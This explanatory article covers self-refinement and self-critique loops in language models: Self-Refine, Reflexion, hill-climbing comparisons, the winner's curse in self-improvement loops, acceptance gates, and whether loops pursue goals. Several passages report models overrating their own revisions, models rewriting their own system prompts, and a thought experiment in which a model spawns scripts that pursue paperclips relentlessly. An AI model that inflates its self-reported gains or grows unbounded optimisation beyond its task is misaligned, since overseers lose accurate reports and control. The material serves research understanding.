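# Iterated Self-Refinement and Self-Critique in Language Models

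## How a refine, critique and revise loop works

Iterated self-refinement is a technique in which a language model critiques its own output and then revises it, usually over several rounds. A program sends the model a task and receives a first output. The program sends that output back with a request for a critique, then sends both the output and the critique with a request for a better version. It repeats these two steps, in what is called a refinement loop, until a stopping rule is met. Researchers also call the technique self-correction, especially when the task has a right answer, as in arithmetic or programming.

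People routinely feed a model's revision back to it for another pass in scientific writing, coding, summarisation and agent systems (programs in which a model takes actions through tools), according to *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026). Much of the research is based on the hypothesis that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, trace to work from 2022 on model-written critiques. If so, a model could find faults in a draft that it could not have avoided while writing it. Two designs from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, turned this idea into specific procedures, and later studies keep returning to them.

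### What a model does when it generates text

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any stretch of text it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, write the probability of a whole output $y$, given an input $x$, as a product of these single steps:

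$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers set during training. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The context is everything the model conditions on at a given moment, and the prompt is the part that a user or a program supplies.

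How random the draw is depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score for each token, the logit $z$, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities. Temperature is a number $T$ by which the program divides the scores beforehand, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) sets out:

$$P_T(k) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v/T}}$$

Here $P_T(k)$ is the probability that token $k$ comes next, $z_k$ is its score, and the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. The higher-scoring token comes up about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. At the limit of zero the program always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding, though Real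 Python, a programming reference site, warns that even a setting of 0 does not make results fully reproducible. Users can no longer adjust the temperature on some current models, because Anthropic's programming interface rejects any value except 1.0 on models newer than Claude Opus 4.6.

Chance therefore enters a refinement loop at every step. Two runs from the same draft can produce different critiques, and so different revisions.

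The model's weights stay the same throughout the loop. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) class this kind of procedure as post-hoc correction, which works on an output after the model has generated it, without changing the model's parameters. One round can affect the next only through text in the context. Once a program discards that text, nothing from the loop carries over to the next task. A model "learns" within a loop only in the sense that it conditions on earlier text.

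Ordinary software outside the model usually runs the loop. Welleck and colleagues use the term meta-generation for programs of this sort, which call the model as one black-box component among others. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes refinement as one way of using more computation when a model is in use. Refinement is sequential because each state comes from the one before it, $n_{t+1} = \mathrm{Refine}(n_t)$. A parallel method draws several answers independently and then combines them. Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several sampled answers, is the parallel method that researchers most often compare with refinement loops. Developers can also train a model to check and extend its own reasoning inside one long output, without an outer program to prompt it. Zhang and colleagues treat that as a separate category.

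### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its plainest form. One model $\mathcal{M}$ does all the work, under three prompts: $p_{\text{gen}}$ for writing a first draft, $p_{\text{fb}}$ for criticising a draft and $p_{\text{refine}}$ for revising one. The symbol $\|$ joins pieces of text end to end. Given a task $x$, the procedure starts with a draft:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

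Next, the model receives the task and its current draft, and generates feedback:

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

The program then checks a stop condition. If the condition does not hold, the model produces a new version:

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \ldots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

One round takes three model calls and two rounds take five, which matters when comparing a refinement loop with methods that simply sample more answers.

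Along with its instructions, each prompt contains a few worked examples, a technique known as few-shot prompting. The drafting prompt pairs tasks with outputs, the feedback prompt adds a critique to each pair, and the refinement prompt also adds the improved output. Madaan and colleagues wanted critiques to be actionable, meaning that they propose a concrete change, and specific, meaning that they identify the words or lines to change.

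Their code example has both. The task is to write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to N. The first draft, $y_0$, correctly computes the sum by looping through the numbers and adding each to a running total. The feedback, $fb_0$, is that the code is slow because it uses brute force, and that it should use the formula $n(n+1)/2$ instead. The revision, $y_1$, is a single line that returns the formula's value. For N equal to a million, the draft performs about a million additions, while the revision needs one addition, one multiplication and one division. The algorithm never runs either version, so the diagnosis of slowness and the claim that the formula gives the same result, though correct here, both rest on text that the model generated.

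The refinement prompt includes every earlier draft and critique, which Madaan and colleagues intended to keep the model from repeating past mistakes. The formula for the feedback step includes only the task and the current draft, so the critique of the third draft doesn't consider what was wrong with the first and could recommend a change that an earlier round already reversed. The refinement prompt also grows with each round and could eventually exceed the model's maximum context size.

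The stop condition, $\text{stop}(fb_t, t)$, either ends the loop after a set number of rounds or uses a signal from the feedback, such as a score or a statement that no more changes are necessary. Most of the published experiments allowed at most four rounds. When the loop relies on feedback, it ends once the model judges its own work acceptable, and that judgment can be wrong. One of the worked examples in the paper's prompts contains this error. The task is to write a sentence containing the words "animal", "catch", "horse", "lasso" and "ride". The feedback on two successive drafts correctly lists "animal" as missing. The final sentence, about a cowboy catching the horse with a lasso and riding it, still omits the word, but the feedback lists nothing as missing.

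The algorithm returns $y_t$, the version that is current when the loop stops. It never compares a new version with the old one, so a revision that makes the text worse still replaces the better draft, and the next round starts from the worse version. In the acronym experiments, the model generated acronyms for a long title and scored each on qualities such as ease of pronunciation. For one title, four rounds produced USTACCSF, TACC-SIM, TACCSF and TACC-SIMF, with total scores of 11, 17, 12 and 17 out of 25. If the loop had stopped at the third version, it would have returned an acronym that scored five points lower than the second.

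Madaan and colleagues noticed the problem and, for acronyms, kept the version with the highest mark across all rounds. They used a similar method for dialogue, with the model marking each reply on ten qualities, but excluded the initial reply from the choice. Self-Refine therefore uses two selection rules, keeping either the last version or the one with the highest mark. Its results, including large gains in raters' preferences on several open-ended tasks, come from a mixture of the two. The same model generated the text and assigned the marks.

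### Reflexion

Many tasks have no single draft to revise. For example, an agent searching a simulated house for an object takes a long series of actions, and the only feedback may be that it failed. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a loop for such tasks, with three working parts and a memory.

An actor, which is a prompted language model, attempts the task and produces a trajectory $\tau_t$, the full record of its actions and the environment's responses. An evaluator $M_e$ turns the trajectory into a score, $r_t = M_e(\tau_t)$, which is often just success or failure. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model uses the trajectory, the score and the existing memory to generate a short reflection $sr_t$ on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program adds this reflection to the memory, resets the task, and runs the actor again with the memory in its context.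 The loop ends when an attempt passes the evaluator or the trials run out. The memory holds only the most recent reflections, usually one to three, to stay within the model's context limit.

Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion as verbal reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses a reward to adjust the model's weights, but Reflexion leaves the weights unchanged and uses the reward to prompt a paragraph of advice. A failure signal alone contains very little information about which of, say, thirty actions was the bad one, so the model tries to work that out in its written reflection.

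In one example from AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first trial it opened drawer after drawer before finding a mug on desk 1, next to a lamp. It carried the mug to desk 2 and twice tried to use the lamp from there, but nothing happened and the trial failed. In its reflection, the agent concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and that the next trial should begin there. On the second trial it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The useful part of the reflection seems to have been the lamp's location, since the agent still took the mug first.

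The evaluator changes with the task. AlfWorld reports only whether a task is complete, so Shinn and colleagues added a hand-written rule: the agent reflects and starts again if it repeats an action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. As an alternative, they had a language model classify the attempt. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles, the evaluator checked whether the agent's answer matched the correct one. For programming, the model generated up to six unit tests (small checks that a function returns the expected value for a given input), and an interpreter or compiler ran the code against them.

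Self-Refine edits a draft, while Reflexion tries a task again after a signal of failure. In Self-Refine, the model is given the previous version to improve, and the new version is likely to keep much of it. In Reflexion's household tasks, the agent starts over from the initial state of the room, with a few sentences of advice in place of the old attempt. The two methods differ less in programming, where the context for Reflexion's actor includes its previous code, the test results and the reflection, so the new attempt amounts to an edit.

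The two loops also treat a good first attempt differently. Reflexion keeps it if the evaluator passes it, while Self-Refine revises it unless the stop condition is met. Reflexion therefore depends on an accurate evaluator. If the model's own unit tests pass a faulty program, the loop ends and submits that program. If the tests fail a correct program, the model reflects on a problem that does not exist. Shinn and colleagues consider the second error less harmful, because the model may still identify the bad test and keep its code.

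### Where the feedback comes from

Pan and colleagues divide correction into three roles. A model produces the output, a critic assesses it, and a refiner repairs it. In Self-Refine, one model fills all three roles, and the main question in the literature is whether a model can usefully critique its own output.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "intrinsic self-correction" in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* for revision in which the model gets no information beyond the task and its own earlier output. The model has to decide for itself whether that output is wrong and whether to keep it. External feedback comes from outside the model, such as a test result, a page from a search engine, a critique from a different model or a comment from a person. A typical example is a code interpreter's error message, which can reveal a fault that the model would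 miss however many times it reread the code.

Some experiments use an oracle label, the known correct answer, to decide when revision stops. After each round, the program compares the model's answer with the label and ends the loop if the answer is right. Otherwise, the model tries again. Accuracy cannot fall, however poor the critiques are, because correct answers are never revised. Huang and colleagues object that anyone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model for it. Kamoi and colleagues consider such experiments unrealistic for the same reason, and say they cannot settle whether models correct themselves.

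The same method can use different kinds of feedback in different experiments. Kamoi and colleagues classify Reflexion's question-answering experiments as using oracle information, and its game and coding experiments as using external tools. Self-Refine counts as intrinsic, but in one version of the maths experiment Madaan and colleagues used the correct answer to decide whether to revise a solution. Kamoi and colleagues also classify the revisions in Constitutional AI as intrinsic. In this Anthropic method, a model rewrites its harmful responses to create training data.

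| Loop | What judges the output | Kind of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine, standard form | The same model, under a feedback prompt | Intrinsic |
| Self-Refine, one version of the maths task | The known answer, which decides whether revision takes place | Oracle label |
| Reflexion, household tasks | The environment's responses, with a hand-written rule or a model's classification | External |
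| Reflexion, HotpotQA questions | An exact match with the known answer | Oracle label |
| Reflexion, programming | Tests that the model generates and an interpreter runs | External |
| Constitutional AI revisions | The same model | Intrinsic |

Some of these placements are matters of degree. In Reflexion's programming loop, the interpreter provides outside information by showing whether the code returned the expected value. But the model chooses that expected value, so if it has misunderstood the problem, the test and the program can both contain the same mistake. Self-Refine also receives a little outside input, because researchers wrote many of the example critiques and revisions in its prompts by hand, and these reflect their judgement about what counts as a good output.

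Kamoi and colleagues also ask whether the first draft could have used the same information as the revision. If the model gets a search engine only at the correction stage, its final answer may well be better than its first, but the gain could come entirely from the search, which the model might have used from the start. They call such a design unfair because it compares the revision with a needlessly weak draft. The objection does not apply to a code interpreter, because the model has to write a program before it can be run.

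Feedback also varies in form, and Pan and colleagues distinguish scores from natural language. A program can rank versions by score, but a score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show the refiner what to change. A written critique can locate the fault and propose a fix, which is why Reflexion turns a score into words, but critiques are harder to compare across versions. Self-Refine has the model generate both scores and critiques in its acronym and dialogue tasks.

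### Hill-climbing

Scores make it possible to compare an old version with a new one, which is the core of hill-climbing, a much older search method. *Advanced Search*, a set of lecture slides by Liang from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes four parts: a current candidate, a set of nearby variants, a score for each, and a rule that lets a variant replace the candidate only if it scores higher. The search repeats these steps until no variant is an improvement. For a salesperson who must visit eight cities and return home by a short route, the candidate is an order of visits, and a variant reverses one stretch of it. The search adopts the variant only if the total distance falls. In first-choice hill-climbing, the program generates variants at random, one at a time, and moves to the first that is better. In both versions, the score never gets worse from one step to the next. The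 search can still end at a local optimum, a candidate that is better than all its nearby variants but worse than another that no single small change can reach.

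## Whether the loop is hill-climbing and whether it pursues a goal

A refinement loop, like a hill-climbing search, is meant to improve a current candidate step by step. The main difference is that a hill-climber discards a new version that is worse than the current one, while the standard form of Self-Refine keeps it.

### Comparing the two procedures

| Part | First-choice hill-climbing | Self-Refine, standard form | Self-Refine, keeping the best mark |
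|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variants | Small random changes | One rewrite by the model, guided by its critique | The same |
| Score | A fixed function, such as total distance | None needed | The model's own marks |
| Acceptance rule | Replace only if the score rises | Always replace | Always replace, then return the version with the highest mark |
| Stopping rule | No variant scores higher | A set number of rounds, or feedback that asks for no more changes | The same |

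Hill-climbing tolerates poor variants because the score filters them out. A language model's revisions are far better informed than random changes. In Self-Refine's example, the model replaced a slow summing loop with a formula in one revision, which a program that altered characters of code at random would almost never do. A loop without a filter can therefore still improve its output, as long as its revisions help more than they hurt.

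Revisions helped on average in the original experiments. On a task that required writing a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, Madaan and colleagues report that the average score rose from 29.0 for first drafts to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three revisions. But many individual drafts could have gotten worse even as the average rose. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that quality can fall between rounds when a task has several criteria and improving one harms another.

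Keeping the version with the highest mark, as Madaan and colleagues did for acronyms, partly fixes this, because the returned version can't have a lower mark than any earlier version in the comparison. But each revision still starts from the latest version, so if the second round spoils a good draft, the third round works on the spoiled one. A hill-climber would go back to the good draft and try a different change. A higher mark also doesn't guarantee a better reply. Models' ratings of their own writing do diverge from human ratings, and if the model overrates long replies, the rule will favour them.

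A program can also decide whether to revise an answer before generating the revision. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a gate. A gate uses only the first answer and how the model generated it, so it can save the computation a revision would take. An acceptance policy chooses between the two answers, so it needs the revision first. For questions with right answers, a gate's gain in accuracy over the first answers is the number of wrong answers corrected by the revisions it allows, minus the number of right answers those revisions make wrong, all divided by the total number of questions.

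Suppose that revising 100 answers would correct 12 and spoil 8, for a net gain of 4. A gate that blocks 6 of the harmful revisions and 5 of the helpful ones leaves 7 corrections and 2 spoiled answers, a gain of 5. If it blocks 9 helpful revisions instead of 5, the gain falls to 1, which is better than never revising but worse than revising everything. A selective rule therefore has to beat both the first drafts and the results of revising everything.

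A language model can run the acceptance step itself. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools to rewrite their own system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new version, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it or declared itself finished. There were 54 runs. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% of its drafts, while GPT-4o rejected 3.6%.

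Stroganov then audited a sample of the adopted changes from runs where the model was told to create a better version of itself. The model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and under the new one. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Over 76 comparisons across five models, the new prompt won 18, the old prompt won 16, and 42 were indistinguishable. All 20 of GPT-4o's comparisons were indistinguishable, while GPT-5.1's changes made answers worse in eight comparisons and better in three.

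Opus did best, with seven wins and one loss in ten comparisons. Most of the wins for the two Claude models came from their first change, which replaced an empty prompt. Their six later changes were as likely to worsen answers as to improve them. The audit used one generated answer per side and a judge that may share the tested model's blind spots, so it could have missed differences that a person would notice. Even so, all of these changes had passed the model's own acceptance step, which evidently filtered out little.

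### Local optima and restarts

The usual remedy for a hill-climber stuck at a local optimum is to restart the search from several random points and keep the best result. If each run has a one in five chance of finding the best route, ten independent runs have an 89% chance of finding it at least once.

A local optimum is harder to identify in a refinement loop because nobody can list every revision that a model might write, whereas a program can list every reversal of one stretch of an eight-city route. If the model suggests no more changes, this shows only that it found no fault on that occasion. Standard Self-Refine also accepts worse versions, so it can leave a local optimum where a hill-climber would have stopped. Simulated annealing, another classic search method, does this deliberately by accepting worse candidates with a probability that falls as the search goes on. Self-Refine has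 no such schedule and may abandon a draft whether it is excellent or mediocre.

A language model restarts by writing a new first draft without the old one in its context. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gives some reason to prefer this to further revision. In an experiment on MalAlgoQA, a question-answering benchmark, a model revised its answers up to five times, and each pass was scored by how much information it added about the correct answer. Repeated self-revision stopped adding information after the first pass. Revising from independent samples, or from a different model's answer, sometimes added more information on the first pass, but that gain didn't continue either. The paper recommends using the computation for independent sampling or outside checks instead. Restarts still require choosing among the results, so they depend on the score at least as much as hill-climbing does.

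### The winner's curse

A noisy score can lead the loop to accept a worse draft, even if the score is right on average. Suppose a model marks drafts out of 100, and each mark is equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low. The current draft has a true score of 70, and its earlier marks happened to average exactly 70. The model then writes four revisions, each with a true score of 68, so each gets a mark of either 73 or 63. The probability that all four get 63 is one in 16. In the other 15 cases, at least one revision gets 73 and replaces the current draft. The program then records a gain of 3 points, although the text is 2 points worse.

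This is the winner's curse, in which a version selected for its high score deserves a lower score on average. The error also affects the next round, because the new draft deserves 68 but has a score of 73. A revision that deserves 72 would be an improvement, but its score will be 77 or 67, so the rule accepts it only half the time. Scoring each version 25 times and taking the average would cut the typical random error from 5 points to 1, but would not reduce a bias that all 25 scores share, such as a preference for longer text.

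In October 2026, Hu and Tang's *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured the effect in loops that improve an instruction rather than a single answer. This makes the true gain measurable, because a program can test the instruction on questions with known answers. In each round, a model received the current instruction and four mistakes made under it, then wrote four new versions. The program scored each version on a selection set of $n$ questions and adopted the best one if it beat the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The loop used the same selection set in every round, for up to 20 rounds, while a separate set of 600 questions measured held-out accuracy. The tasks were sorting questions by the type of answer they seek (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

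For a fresh selection set, Hu and Tang derive the average amount by which the measured gain of the best of $K$ candidates exceeds its true gain:

$$(1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma_w$ is the spread of the measured gains within one round, and $h_w^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. With more candidates, the one selected tends to be better, but its measured gain also tends to overstate its real gain by more. If the measured gains have a spread of 10 points and a quarter of the variance is real, the overstatement is about 7.7 points for the best of four and 13.3 for the best of 16.

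The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, and its predictions for real loops were fairly accurate on average. In the first round with 16 questions, the measured gain from adopted changes was 9.1 points too high, and a version of the statistical model that accounts for the acceptance step predicted 9.0. Predictions for individual settings were off by several points in both directions.

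The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting. Hu and Tang then ran a larger study with hypotheses fixed in advance, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and eight repetitions of each condition. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than held-out accuracy. With 256, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

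On Banking77, with a selection set of 16 questions, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error. A larger selection set led to better instructions on TREC but not on GSM8K. On TREC, it raised the smaller model's gain in held-out accuracy from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

The problem persisted when Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and an initial instruction that was already competent. With 16 selection questions and the four planned repetitions, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77. Held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. The same overstatement appeared in GEPA, a published tool that evolves instructions. When Hu and Tang started it from its own best program with 16 validation questions, the reported improvement was 25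 points on each task, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

### Stricter acceptance rules

An obvious response to noise is to demand more evidence before adopting a change. If the noise is independent between candidates, Hu and Tang show that the best rule for a single round is to accept a measured gain only above the threshold

$$\tau^* = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average true effect of a proposed change, $s$ is the spread of the true effects and $e$ is the noise in measuring them. Suppose proposals make things worse by 5 points on average. With noise and spread both at 5 points, the threshold is a measured gain of 5. If the true effects have a spread of only 2.5 points, it rises to 20. Accepting any positive gain is best only when proposals are neutral on average.

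Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules over whole runs with 16 selection questions, and none of them reliably did better than greedy acceptance.

| Rule | When it adopts the best candidate | Held-out result compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar test | When the questions it newly gets right outnumber those it newly gets wrong by more than chance would plausibly produce | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on TREC, for the smaller and larger model |
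| Select-then-confirm | When it wins on one half of the selection set and also beats the current instruction on the other half | 1.6 points lower on average (standard error 1.2) |
| Calibrated Bayes gate | When its measured gain is positive and stays positive after an adjustment for noise and for the effects seen in a pilot run | 2.1 points lower on average (standard error 1.1) |

A strict rule also rejects real improvements, because scores on 16 questions can rarely distinguish them from luck. Hu and Tang suggest another reason, which they call lock-in. An instruction adopted partly by luck has an inflated score on the reused questions, and later candidates have to beat that score. Greedy acceptance may therefore become stricter by itself as the run goes on. Their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

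Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, reached the opposite result a month earlier. Their loops edit a skill document, a written set of working procedures that an agent reads before each task. An edit can raise the average score while breaking tasks that the agent could already do, and Wang and colleagues argue that accepting such edits leads the search into a local optimum. Their gate compares the old and new documents on the same tasks and counts wins $w$ (newly solved) and regressions $\ell$ (newly failed). It accepts an edit only under three conditions:

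- The net gain $w - \lambda\ell$ is positive, where $\lambda \geq 1$ makes a regression count at least as much as a win.
- A statistical test finds that the wins are unlikely to be luck.
- The share of previously solved tasks that the edit breaks stays under a cap.

With $\lambda = 1$, the test computes how often a fair coin would do at least as well as the edit. A coin would match eight wins and no regressions about 0.4% of the time, but it would match or beat five wins and three regressions 36% of the time, so the gate rejects the second edit even though it raises the average.

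Across five benchmarks and four models, this gate lowered the regression rate in 19 of 20 settings and produced the highest final score in all 20. On LiveMath, for example, one model's final score rose from 34.15 to 48.78. The rule nearly guarantees fewer regressions by design, so the final scores are stronger evidence.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues used larger models, an optimiser that limits the size of each edit, and gate settings tuned on separate data, while Hu and Tang ran the McNemar test at a fixed 5% level. The test is also weaker than it looks in both studies because, as Hu and Tang point out, its error rate holds only for one fixed candidate on fresh questions. A loop that picks the best of several candidates and reuses its questions violates both conditions. *ReForge* (2026), which uses a language model to revise video-streaming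 algorithms, has the same weakness. Its acceptance test is meant to reject gains no larger than the noise in a simulation, but it uses the same 16 recorded episodes that the revision came from, and the model receives its earlier candidates' scores on those episodes.

It is therefore still unclear whether a stricter rule produces better results, but a check on unused questions clearly makes the reported gains more accurate. In Hu and Tang's loops, testing the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias and cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This required about a tenth more evaluations. An essay or an email has no answer key, so the nearest equivalent is a rating from a person or a model that had no role in choosing the final version.

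### The argument that a loop adds a goal

A route-planning program finds short routes without wanting anything, and most people would say that a language model answering a single question doesn't want anything either. Several writers argue that something changes when a program calls the model in a loop. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the model on its own as a stateless inference engine that maps prompts to responses. It doesn't start anything itself, and it keeps nothing after it responds. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, concludes that an autonomous system therefore needs a persistent scaffold around the model.

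The outer program supplies the memory, evaluation and persistence that the model lacks. It puts earlier drafts and critiques into the prompt, asks for feedback, and keeps calling the model until the stopping rule is met. Madaan and colleagues tested the effect of feedback in an experiment with ChatGPT. Feedback made a large difference when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review, with scores of 43.2 for specific feedback, 31.2 for generic feedback and 0 for none. It made little difference when the task was to make code faster, where the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

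On this argument, the criterion in the prompt acts as a target. In each round, the model compares the draft with the same criterion and tries to remove any difference, whatever the draft is. If repeatedly correcting departures from a fixed target counts as having a goal, the loop as a whole has that goal, although neither the model nor the outer program has it alone.

The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* takes this idea much further in a thought experiment about where optimisation can take place. A user asks a model for a better way to get a lot of paperclips, and the model replies with a short script. The script calls the model for a list of ideas, calls it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. This grows into a mass of programs that pursue paperclips relentlessly, while the model itself does not change. The story supports the claim that a goal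 can belong to a structure of calls, but it does not show that an ordinary refinement loop has one, because the script acts on the outside world and Self-Refine only edits text.

### A definition of an optimizing system

The argument depends on what counts as moving towards a target. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The definition applies to the whole system, both the thing that changes and whatever changes it, and requires no mind or intention.

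Flint's leading example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It starts with a guess, measures how far the square of the guess is from 2, adjusts the guess slightly and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at the same answer. A ball rolling into a valley also qualifies, and so does a tree, which grows back after losing a branch. Billiard balls do not qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle does not qualify either, because the water stays where it already was and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return.

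In a refinement loop, the draft is the part that changes, and the target set is the texts that satisfy the criterion. The task with 20 to 30 required words seems to fit this description, at least weakly. A missing word is easy to detect, drafts with different omissions can all move towards the same target, and the average score rose with each revision. The mathematics task fits badly. Madaan and colleagues report that ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. With that feedback, the loop leaves wrong answers unchanged along with right ones.

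GPT-4o's longest run in Stroganov's experiment fails for a different reason. It lasted 101 rounds, and in GPT-4o's self-improvement runs about 30% of the distinct words in a typical prompt were new each time, but the judge in the audit could not distinguish the answers produced under successive prompts.

So the same procedure can be an optimizing system for one task and not for another, depending on whether the critique detects departures from the criterion. Being an optimizing system does not show that the procedure pursues a goal, because Flint deliberately defines the category to include things, such as trees, that are not goal-directed agents.

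### Objections to calling it a goal

One objection to saying that the loop pursues a goal is that its criterion comes from outside. A person wrote "make this code faster", and the loop would have worked just as readily on making it slower. Flint calls this property retargetability and treats it as a feature that distinguishes some optimizing systems, such as a robot with a stored destination, from others, such as a ball in a valley. But employees also pursue goals that someone else set, so an outside origin doesn't by itself rule out pursuit. It does show that the loop provides the means of reaching a target but doesn't choose the target.

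*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* suggests the term "scaffolded agent" for such in-between cases. A virus reproduces only by using a cell's machinery, and a scaffolded agent similarly achieves its goals only by using machinery that is not its own. A refinement prompt that contains a criterion could be described this way, since it does nothing until a program feeds it to a model. The essay leaves open whether such a thing should be called an agent, and offers "optimizer" as a less committal term.

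Goal-directed systems normally stop when a task is complete, so the loop could still be pursuing a goal even though it usually halts after a few rounds and nothing of its supposed goal remains. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes most current language agents as built around one bounded objective, which also defines when the work is finished. Halting does limit the kind of persistence the loop can have. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates several kinds, including continuing a task, remembering earlier episodes, keeping learned procedures and retaining permission to act. Self-Refine only continues a task, for a few rounds. Reflexion adds a short memory of earlier attempts at the same task. Neither keeps any authority to act once it has finished, which matters because lasting permissions create a different kind of risk from lasting memory.

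The objection from subgoals is harder to answer. Foster distinguishes executing a policy from generating one. A control program that restores a group of servers to a desired state may run for years without supervision, but a developer has fixed in advance what it does in each situation. An agent in Foster's sense works out what to do as it runs. Self-Refine's outer program is of the fixed kind, because it always prompts the model for a critique and then for a revision. The model has some freedom within that sequence. It replaced the summing loop with a formula, which nobody had specified, but it cannot look something up, ask a question or put the task aside.

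Reflexion is closer to generating a policy, since its household agent chose its own actions and planned to begin the next trial at desk 1. If the agent's actions in the simulated house count as tools, it also fits the working definition that the software developer Simon Willison adopted in September 2025, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Standard Self-Refine has the loop but no tools. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that even Reflexion and related methods changed the practical unit of design without settling the problem of agency.

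Texts that a model revises repeatedly often stop changing. The most fundamental objection to calling the final text the loop's goal is that a process can settle into a state without pursuing it. Dovetail, a research group working on the foundations of agency, distinguishes agents that are "trying" to bring about a change from a ball that rolls into a valley. A review posted with Flint's essay makes a related criticism. It argues that an agent can steer towards an outcome in many different environments without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so agency requires learning as well as optimisation. By that standard, a loop that always ends in the phrasing the model tends to produce has an attractor but is not pursuing a goal.

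### Observations that would tell the views apart

Flint's essay contains a useful test, in which a robot's goal is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley. If someone puts a barrier across the slope, a ball rolling on its own stops there, while a capable robot lifts the ball over it. An experimenter could test a refinement loop in the same way by blocking the usual fix. In the summing task, they could forbid the formula and see whether the model finds another way to make the code faster or only polishes the slow version. This tests for what *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) calls goal persistence, which means that a system changes its strategy when an approach fails but keeps the same goal.

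In a second experiment, the experimenter would damage the draft between rounds, for example by deleting required words or inserting an error, and check whether later revisions repair it. The experimenter would also have to damage the stored history, because Self-Refine's refinement prompt contains every earlier draft and the model could restore the text by copying. Copying would show that the loop has a memory, but not that the criterion steers it. The experimenter should also measure recovery from outside the loop, since the winner's curse and shared biases can raise the loop's own scores without any recovery.

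The most direct test of whether the loop pursues a goal would be to change the criterion while keeping the draft and the model the same. If the loop pursues the criterion, different criteria should produce different final texts, and different drafts revised under one criterion should produce similar ones. If the final texts are similar whatever the criterion, the model's own habits explain the result better.

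Stroganov's experiment comes close to this, because it ran each model with no assigned goal, with a directive to become happier, and with a directive to become better. The happiness directive had a marked effect. Fourteen of its 18 final prompts had a philosophical tone, and eight no longer referred to a user. The prompts written with no goal and those written to become better differed only weakly, which suggests that a vague criterion such as "better" leaves the outcome largely to the model's defaults. When a run stopped depended more on the model than on the directive. Both Claude models stopped on their own in all nine of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine.

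## A probability model of repeated correction

For tasks with right answers, a short calculation from two measured rates can predict the accuracy at which a refinement loop will settle, and whether that is higher or lower than the accuracy of the first drafts. The correction rate, $c$, is the share of wrong answers that a revision makes right. The corruption rate, $\gamma$, is the share of right answers that a revision makes wrong. The calculation treats every answer as either right or wrong and assumes both rates stay the same in every round.

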